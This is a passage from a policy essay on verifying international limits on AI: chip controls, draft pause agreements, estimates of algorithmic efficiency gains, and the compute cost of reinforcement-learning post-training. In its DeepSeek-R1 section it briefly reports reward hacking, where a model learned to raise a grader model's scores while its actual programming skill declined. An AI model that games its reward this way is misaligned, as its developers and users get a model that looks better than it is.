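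4. Would other signs reveal the gains? Arnold suggests following talent and energy as well as chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spies. To be useful, a sign has to appear in nearly all dangerous projects and in few ordinary ones. A spy who hears about only half of them may do little to calm a government that believes its survival is at stake.

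## The view that hardware must be limited before the software arrives

A state that can't see its rival's algorithms can still try to limit the chips they run on. Some writers argue that because software progress is hard to see, states should act earlier, when a rival makes advanced chips or gathers them in large numbers, without waiting to learn how it uses them. This argument assumes that a dangerous AI system needs a lot of hardware. Better software keeps lowering that amount, so these writers also have to decide what to do about research.

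### Moving the red line back

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis criticizes MAIM's red line as late and blurry, and he also thinks sabotage would slow a project down without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they could notice tampering and go back to a copy saved before it happened. Even Stuxnet probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and AI chips vary in make and belong to several companies. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing at a reduced speed. He admits the sample is limited.

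Abecassis doubts that the prospect of a delay would deter a government that believes world dominance is at stake. Threatening wider attacks might deter it, but he considers that far more dangerous. He would rather states forestall advanced AI altogether, with red lines at the fabrication of advanced chips or at the concentration of compute that frontier AI requires. He expects this to make monitoring and denial practical but to delay some of AI's benefits. The proposal takes only a few lines of his essay, and he doesn't say how many chips would be too many.

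The earlier line better meets several of his seven conditions for deterrence. Few factories can make advanced chips, so a rival knows where to look. An attack on hardware also does more lasting damage than an attack on a training run, because nobody can restore a chip factory from a saved copy. But a credible will to attack is harder to establish. When a factory opens, its chips might go to ordinary cloud computing, and a government would have to risk a war over what somebody could do with them years later. That is a good reason to seek an agreement first and keep the threat for those who break it.

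### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

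The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, about 5×10²⁴. Developers could therefore no longer train models on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

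Satellites could not enforce these limits, because at the rate used earlier for a chip of the H100 class, about 320 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, too few for outside observers to find reliably. The coalition would instead have to locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inside those facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. An owner who obeyed the chip limit and worked alone would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and almost five years to reach the upper one.

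Post-training fits awkwardly into this scheme. The main text of the draft sets its limits in total training FLOP, without distinguishing a large pre-training run from a small amount of reinforcement learning on a finished model. A developer who found a way to gain much more from that reinforcement learning could improve a model considerably with little compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or of inference would pose a major risk to the agreement, and that there might be little warning of it.

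This is one reason the draft pairs chip controls with restrictions on research, and ordinary progress is another. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that pace, a job that would have taken 16 chips almost five years would take them about 67 days. Inspectors would need to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A single invention can also reduce the necessary FLOP faster than the trend. By the estimate they cite, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. Somebody might also develop a kind of AI that doesn't rely on deep learning and needs far less hardware.

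Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They want to restrict only work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and leave room for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be of some use.

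The research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the agreement, since they require states to detect the kind of progress that chip limits were supposed to make less important. But with the chip limits in place, an undetected discovery would do less harm. If a dangerous system needed a thousand times as much compute as the agreement allows, secret research that improved efficiency at the usual threefold a year would take a little over six years to close the gap. A developer with no chip limit could use each improvement at once. The six-year estimate assumes a steady trend, and a few inventions on the scale of the transformer would make it shorter.

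### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, also calls for a deal between the United States and China, but under it AI research would be published, whereas Scher and colleagues would prohibit some research. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its plan is a scenario that the group recommends but doesn't expect to happen. In the scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, let capability rise slowly, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and move on towards superintelligence in 2040. According to the accompanying announcement, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

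Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They then locate the existing chips, using sales records and the visibility of large data centres. Next they move the chips to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect the other's computing. New training takes place only there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. The technology to monitor the whitesites doesn't exist yet, and Alexander says it would take one to two years to prepare. The extra cost looks modest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, put it at single-digit billions of dollars for the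 initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

The plan deals with hidden software by requiring "total research transparency". Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, takes this to mean that everyone could see roughly whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and designs for new architectures, and could run the same experiments. If one government disliked what it saw, the two governments would discuss it and might agree to ban it. Cotra calls this degree of openness truly radical, and it would be a great change for companies that now treat their training methods as trade secrets.

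Openness would help honest participants judge each other, because they would know both the chips and the methods at each site. It would also give those methods to anyone running a secret project. The proposed way to limit this is to raise capability mainly with more chips, which a secret project can't copy, and less with better algorithms, which it can. A secret project would then start with roughly the same published methods as everyone else but fall behind for lack of hardware, unless it made a large discovery of its own.

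Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. In Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips, 1.5% is about 300,000. If each matched an H100, they could perform about 9×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, roughly 900 times the ceiling in the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. The AI Futures Project relies on the share, because it expects a small project to progress slowly while the monitored ones stay far ahead. It has a good case if the pace of research depends mainly on compute, but keeping hidden chips to 1.5% of the total offers little protection if one discovery can make up for a hundredfold shortage of chips.

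### Hardware that piles up during a pause

Chip factories keep running during a training pause unless the agreement stops them too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) presents an economic model in which a leader and a follower both stop advancing while their chip stocks continue to grow. If the follower then secretly resumes work, it reaches the leader's frozen level in less time than it would have needed at the start of the pause, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

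In Gan's illustrative calibration, compute doubles every six months, so after two years the follower has 16 times as much. The model assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research is four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74, rather than to 3, because the follower also learns from the leader's published or leaked methods, and extra chips don't speed that up. At the start of the pause, this learning accounts for about 81% of the follower's progress.

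A leader that needed three months to respond to a secret advance would therefore have nine months to spare at the start of the pause and less than three after two years, even though both sides appeared to comply.

These numbers depend heavily on the inputs. Gan assumes the doubling time, the square-root rule and the rate at which better models speed up research. The follower's initial lag of six months and starting catch-up time of 12 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and are also judgements. Gan chose the speeds of the follower's own research and of its learning from the leader to fit those two figures. Only the 5.74 months is therefore a result of the model, and it is not a forecast for China. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since it only requires that more compute makes research faster. A project confined to a few hidden chips would also gain less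 from a growing national stock than Gan's follower, which advances at full speed.

The result favours Abecassis's suggestion to draw the line at chip fabrication. Scher and colleagues would track new chips but allow factories to make them, and Plan A deliberately expands compute. Both rely on inspectors to keep the growing stock of chips from being used for forbidden work. Limiting production would remove this cause of the shrinking window, but it would also remove chips that people want for other purposes.

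### Installed chips, lost benefits and enforcement

Even if chip production stopped completely, companies would keep the chips they already have. Investigators may never trace about a million of these, enough for some 3,000 clusters that could each perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. A country could also expel inspectors and immediately start training on its known chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against decommissioning because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI, and they hope that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement can make up for the shorter warning. They concede that their plan may depend too much on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute, and that waiting would make it less likely to work.

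Hardware limits would also do immediate harm, whether or not the danger is real. Scher and colleagues list the loss of useful AI capabilities, the end of the American lead, and damage to industry and financial markets. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides, and they fear that a political backlash will produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. They would set thresholds for automated AI research and, if developers crossed one, give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. That would do much less damage than a halt, but it would again require seeing what a company is doing with its chips. Alexander expects enormous economic growth even under Plan A's slower schedule, so he sees little conflict between caution and abundance. A reader who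 expects less benefit or less danger from AI will find the harm harder to justify.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues object that a moratorium without enforcement is toothless. The objection is reasonable, because a government that suspects its rival of secretly continuing has little reason to stop. It applies less well to the draft agreement, which provides for inspections, export controls and sanctions, and allows members to disrupt a forbidden project by other means if those fail. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and suggest working towards an agreement in stages.

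Enforcement would also be uneven. The United States and China together could put great pressure on almost any other country. If one of the two broke the agreement, the other could impose sanctions and restart its own programme, but stopping the offender's project would require the kind of sabotage that MAIM threatens. It would probably have earlier warning and already know where the data centres were.

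## How far better algorithms stretch the same hardware

How long a limit on hardware stays useful depends on how quickly developers learn to get more out of each chip. The draft agreement of November 2025 relies on an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability fall threefold a year. Other estimates run from about twofold to sixtyfold, partly because researchers know little about how much compute most developers use. The estimates also measure different kinds of progress, and the highest ones are of little use for judging how far ahead a rival could get with the chips it already has.

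### Three ways to save training compute

A more efficient pre-training method reaches the same performance with fewer FLOP. Some savings come only from dividing a budget better. By the formula given earlier, a training run takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, for N parameters and D tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described the trade-off with a formula that people know as the Chinchilla scaling law, after one of their models:

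L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, and E is the part that no model can remove. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text. Many developers had followed an earlier rule from OpenAI, which led them to build models too large for their training text.

Suppose, for simplicity, that A and B are equal and both exponents are one third. If a developer builds a model eight times larger than ideal and trains it on an eighth of the ideal amount of text, the model-size error halves but the text error doubles, so their sum rises from 2 units to 2.5. A balanced run could reach 2.5 with about half the ideal parameters and half the ideal text, using 3.8 times fewer FLOP than the lopsided run. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the new rule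 cut the FLOP needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four.

A mixture-of-experts model saves FLOP by using only some of its parameters for each token. Some of its layers contain many blocks, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. This gives the model much of the benefit of a larger size without all the extra computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the saving at about twofold, based on published comparisons.

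Better software can also speed up attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, without reducing the number of FLOP. FlashAttention, a 2022 method, reorders the calculation so that chips spend less time fetching data from memory. The result is mathematically the same, but the run finishes sooner. An observer who assumes that a rival's chips reach 25% of their peak speed will underestimate a run's compute if better software has raised that to 35%. Other changes to attention help mainly when a finished model answers users. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives multi-query attention, one of these changes, a factor of 1 for training, meaning that it saves no training compute.

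### Estimates of the yearly saving

Ho and colleagues (2024) collected results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predict text from Wikipedia and a standard collection of English writing, with complete data for 231 models. They then modified the Chinchilla formula so that a model's parameters and training text counted for more each year. The best-fitting rate of increase implied that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

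A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly saving of

r = 2^(12/h)

so 8 months is 2.8 times a year, and the interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3 times. The calculation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which is false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of this research, one of the study's authors accepts that this could be a serious flaw, and mentions an argument that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

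Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Individual tests soon become too easy to tell new models apart, so they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They then related a model's score S to its training FLOP, C, with the same kind of straight line that Ruan and colleagues used:

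S = k × ln(C) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in the same way within each generation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of all developers, b rose by 0.297 a year. A model built a year later can therefore reach the same score with ln(C) lower by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, which is a sixfold reduction in FLOP.

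The least reliable input is k, because it is estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 generation alone would give a fourfold yearly saving and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and with statistical error the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. If more compute improves models only a little, the calculation attributes the rest of the improvement to better algorithms.

The same data suggest that a developer could gain about 0.3 units of capability a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, without any construction or increase in training compute. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so by this estimate the developer would still cover about half that distance every year. Some of the gain comes from post-training, since the scores describe finished models.

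MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method and gets much higher numbers. The author chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold fall per year. An average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was 57-fold, which the author rounds to 60. Results for single scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and the author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

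Epoch AI reviewed these and other estimates, and its best guess is a gain of ten times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. The table puts the central figures on one scale. Its last column gives the time to a tenfold saving, which would bring the 100,000-chip run from the earlier example down to the edge of reliable detection.

| Estimate | Progress it describes | Saving per year | Halving time | Time to a tenfold saving |
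|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Most capable models, mostly pre-training | 6× | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 3 months | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57× | 2 months | 7 months |

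### Why it costs less to follow

The two highest rates describe *catch-up progress*, in which a developer reaches a level that another has already reached. *Frontier progress* means reaching a new level. Its rate is harder to measure because that requires knowing how well an older method would have done with far more compute, which usually nobody has tested.

Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is reachable, and they may know something about how the leader got there. They can also train on text that a stronger model produced. They look efficient because they are compared with a pioneer, and a company that wants to be first may spend more on chips rather than wait for a cheaper method.

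In a well-known example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which have faster links between chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), it performed about the same as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. If each run had lasted 90 days, Meta would have needed about 14,300 chips and DeepSeek about 1,300. Outsiders could probably find a building with 14,300 chips but might well miss one with 1,300. However, some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and Meta's run may have been a poor comparison.

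Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, raised the second point in comments on MIRI's post. He said the developers of Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3 had made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so anyone who catches up with those models looks fast. He suggested measuring separately how quickly others catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When the post's author reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah agreed that the two models had not been driving the result.

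Shah's other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and recent models do more computation before they answer, which replaces some training compute. One comparison in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* shows the effect. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its predecessor Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to run because its answers used many more tokens. Shah still thought three times a year was too low for catch-up, and his forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a saving of about 13 times, not far from the author's 20.

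Catch-up rates show how soon a smaller group could afford an existing capability, which matters to anyone trying to keep that capability from spreading. The leader's effective compute doesn't necessarily grow as fast. Epoch AI points out that training on a stronger model's output makes it cheaper to match that model but doesn't help a developer surpass it with the same compute. The frontier rates are the relevant ones for MAIM, because it tries to stop one state from getting far ahead of the others.

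These rates show roughly how large an advantage a leader could hide. If algorithms improve r-fold a year and the leader's methods are t months ahead of its rival's, the advantage is r^(t/12). Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might be about six months behind the United States. If better methods accounted for that whole lead, the advantage would be a factor of 1.7 at the slowest rate in the table, 2.4 at sixfold a year and 3.2 at tenfold. Even with a perfect chip count, an observer's estimate of useful FLOP is uncertain by about a factor of two, so a lead like this would distort the estimate but not make it worthless. To hide a tenfold advantage at sixfold a year, the leader would have to keep all its improvements secret for about 15 months.

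### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues have evidence that the most important efficiency gains differ in size between small and large training runs, which that calculation does not account for. They began by training small transformers, with no more than 29 million parameters, and removing improvements one at a time to see how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7 relative to an LSTM, the kind of network many language models used before the transformer. But the improvements partly overlap, and a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

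By contrast, the rate in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implies a total saving of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the rest might have come from, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. They found that extra compute reduced the transformer's error faster than the LSTM's. If the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to C^(−a), and a is larger for the new method than for the old one, then

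saving ∝ C^(1 − a_old / a_new)

so the saving increases with the size of the run. If the old exponent were 80% of the new one, for instance, every tenfold increase in compute would make the saving 1.6 times larger.

They estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017 training runs. At the scale of 2023 runs, switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla balance by another 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. Together they give a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. This dependence on scale may explain why estimates for the transformer differ so much. Scher and colleagues cite a factor of 7.2, close to the gain in the smallest of these experiments.

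The large figures are extrapolations. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Large LSTMs might also have better settings that researchers have had little reason to look for. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

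Better training data is another possible explanation. Efficiency gains of ten times a year would compound to a millionfold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI's reviewer doubts that differences in design can explain that much. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the improvements in public training text over a similar period. GPT-2 was trained on about 9 billion tokens, mostly from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Recent collections draw on the whole web, and their makers use trained classifiers to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han attribute most of the progress in their experiment to data, but they call it naive to conclude that most AI progress in those years was just data engineering.

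Progress on fixed hardware depends on which explanation is right. Training budgets grew about fourfold a year over the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. If much of the measured saving came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, gains would slow for a developer that stopped adding compute, and the yearly rates would overstate how much a rival could gain on its existing hardware. Gains from better data probably depend less on scale, so they could continue on the same chips. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks both explanations play a part, and notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which fits the data explanation better than the scale one.

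### Whether a jump could come without warning

A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. By their account, only one change between 2012 and 2023 brought a gain of far more than tenfold. One case in eleven years is weak evidence for a forecast, but it suggests that another advance of that size is unlikely in any particular year and fairly likely within a couple of decades.

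The transformer gave no one an immediate decisive advantage. Its inventors published it in 2017, when training runs were small, and its advantage grew over the following years as developers built larger clusters. Outsiders could read the paper and see the data centers being built. A successor would appear when several companies already have enormous clusters, so its inventor could use it at full scale in the next training run without any change visible from outside. This is probably the most realistic version of the breakthrough Arnold fears.

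Dependence on scale also limits where such a jump could happen. If a new architecture cuts the compute needed by a factor of several hundred in a very large run but only by a factor of eight in a tiny one, a hidden site with a thousand chips will gain much less from it than a company with a hundred thousand. The developers that gain most are therefore those whose data centres rivals already know about.

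### The compute needed to find a better method

Whether a small hidden team could find such a method depends partly on how much compute the research takes. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the FLOP of all the models its researchers had trained and the speed of their hardware. About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half needed no more FLOP than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2.

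The transformer was among the algorithmic innovations that took the least compute to develop. Its development used a single machine with eight chips and about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100-class chip could now do in a little over a day. The experiments behind the Chinchilla law took about 10²³ FLOP, and those behind DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and its latent attention took slightly more. These are large amounts for a university, but a cluster of 1,000 H100s could do any of them in less than a week. The compute needed to find an innovation seems to have little to do with its value, since Chinchilla took about 2,600 times as much as the transformer and reduced compute requirements by a factor of 3.7.

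Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these were ways of spreading a model across many chips, which researchers could test in a few steps without training a model to completion. They needed a lot of hardware for a short time, but even the most demanding one used the equivalent of fewer than 500 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility with twice that many would look like many other commercial buildings. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

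Barnett found that, among algorithmic innovations that took a significant number of FLOP to develop, the FLOP required grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, which is still ten to a hundred times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

His figures leave out much of the research. They cover only experiments reported in papers about successful ideas, so they omit failed ideas, early exploration, and work at companies that don't publish. Many of the papers also tested an idea only on small models, so the figures omit later work by others to find out whether it worked on large ones.

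That last step can take a lot of compute, because small experiments can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The opposite can happen too, and Gundlach and colleagues think a valuable method might even do worse than existing ones in small tests. For example, OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text was nearly as efficient as the Chinchilla rule at the sizes OpenAI's researchers had tested, and the difference became large only in bigger runs.

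Barnett concludes that caps on compute would not slow algorithmic progress much by themselves, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow it substantially. They disagree less than it seems, because they measure progress differently. Barnett counts every innovation equally and asks what it took to come up with each one. Gundlach and colleagues weight innovations by how much compute they save, and ask what it takes to recognise a good one and benefit from it. A state with few chips could probably keep producing ideas, but it would have trouble telling which ones work at the frontier.

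The difficulty for a secret project depends on how large its tests have to be. At the rate used earlier for an H100-class chip, a test run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips for about a month. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take the same cluster most of a year. A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish it in a month, but outsiders would have a reasonable chance of finding a cluster that size. A secret project that had to try dozens of ideas at the larger size would need either many years or a building that its rivals could see. A company with 100,000 chips could run each of those tests in a month on a tenth of its cluster, and its site would look no different from outside.

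## Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning improves an existing base model, whereas a company has to carry out a large pre-training run to benefit from a better pre-training method. By one outside estimate, reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of OpenAI's first "reasoning" model in 2024, yet that model scored far higher on mathematics tests than its predecessors. For about a year, developers could make large gains this way on the chips they already had.

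### How the training works

The method needs problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with the known one in mathematics, and runs the model's code against tests in programming. The model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The program scores every attempt, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer then updates the model's weights to make the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely, and repeats this process thousands of times.

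The update follows a formula called the *policy gradient*:

∇J(θ) = average over problems and attempts of [ A(y) × ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here x is a problem, y is one attempt at it, and θ is the model's weights. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with those weights produces that attempt. J is the average score, which the developer wants to raise, and ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. A(y), the *advantage*, is the attempt's score minus the average score of all attempts at the same problem. The weights change so that above-average attempts become more probable and below-average ones less probable, in proportion to how far each was from the average.

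If the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds four times, its average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The training therefore works only on problems the base model can already solve some of the time, and developers need a large supply of them.

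Reinforcement learning (RL) also uses computation inefficiently. An attempt may be thousands of tokens long, but the grader gives it a single score, so the update reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including any wrong turns. In pre-training, the model can learn something from each token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that RL gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does.

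Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is inference, the same kind of work that chips do when they answer users. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which some chips generate attempts with software built for fast inference, while the rest update the weights. From outside, a data centre doing this would probably look like one serving customers.

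### DeepSeek-R1

In the best-documented example, DeepSeek researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. They had pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report that they first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. They skipped the usual first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates written examples, because they suspected that human examples would keep it from finding better ways to reason. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, so 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. The team's version of the policy gradient limited how much one update could change the probability of an attempt and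 penalised the model for drifting far from a recent copy of itself.

During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer without the model being told to write more, and it began to check and revise its own work. Late in the run, the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and answer length and scores both jumped. Part of the gain therefore came from more computation per answer, which is needed every time the model is used.

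R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, the team trained DeepSeek-R1 in several stages that alternated imitation of good examples with reinforcement learning. The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant DeepSeek built from the same base model, and with OpenAI's o1.

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
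|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.5% | 90.8% | 91.8% |

The gains are largest in mathematics and competitive programming, where answers are quick to check. Software repair improved much less, and Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on it because the tests took too long to run. For tasks with no definite answer, a second model scored responses for helpfulness, and the trained model learned to raise its scores while its programming got worse. Developers call this *reward hacking*, and it limits the method to skills that can be graded reliably.

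DeepSeek estimated that R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 H800 chip-hours in total, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Training R1-Zero took 512 chips for 198 hours, training R1 took the same chips for about 80 hours, and generating examples for R1 to imitate took another 5,000 chip-hours. The two training runs lasted less than 12 days combined. Outsiders would be unlikely to spot a site with so few chips.

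The $300,000 figure leaves out the base model, which took 19 times as many chip-hours as the reasoning training. It also leaves out salaries and trial runs with a smaller model on older Nvidia chips. The figure uses a rate of $2 an hour, which is not the price of owning the hardware. At the value Scher and colleagues put on an H100-equivalent, 512 chips would cost about $16 million. DeepSeek therefore did not build a rival to o1 for $300,000. Adding reasoning added about 5% to what the base model had cost.

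Those omissions matter less for detection because DeepSeek published the base model's weights. Another developer can download them and needs compute only for the reinforcement learning. At the rate used earlier for an H100-class chip, the extra training took at most 2×10²³ FLOP. That alone is below the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft agreement of November 2025, though training the base model took more than the ceiling. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's outputs, which took even less compute.

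R1 was a case of catch-up progress, since OpenAI had announced o1 four months earlier and the two models scored about the same.

### o1, o3 and a smaller GPT-5

OpenAI showed with o1, in September 2024, that the method worked at the frontier. In the DeepSeek team's comparison, o1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier flagship, and 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI published charts of o1's scores but removed the numbers from the compute axis. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that o1's total training compute was about 1.01 times that of its base model. OpenAI's next model in the series, o3, used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and both could use far more computation on a hard question than earlier models did.

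Until 2024, developers usually used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. At that ratio, tripling post-training compute would raise the total by only 2%. Epoch AI's analysts thought this was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, which would nearly triple the total. This allowed frontier progress with almost no added training compute, and OpenAI soon used the savings in its main product. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February.

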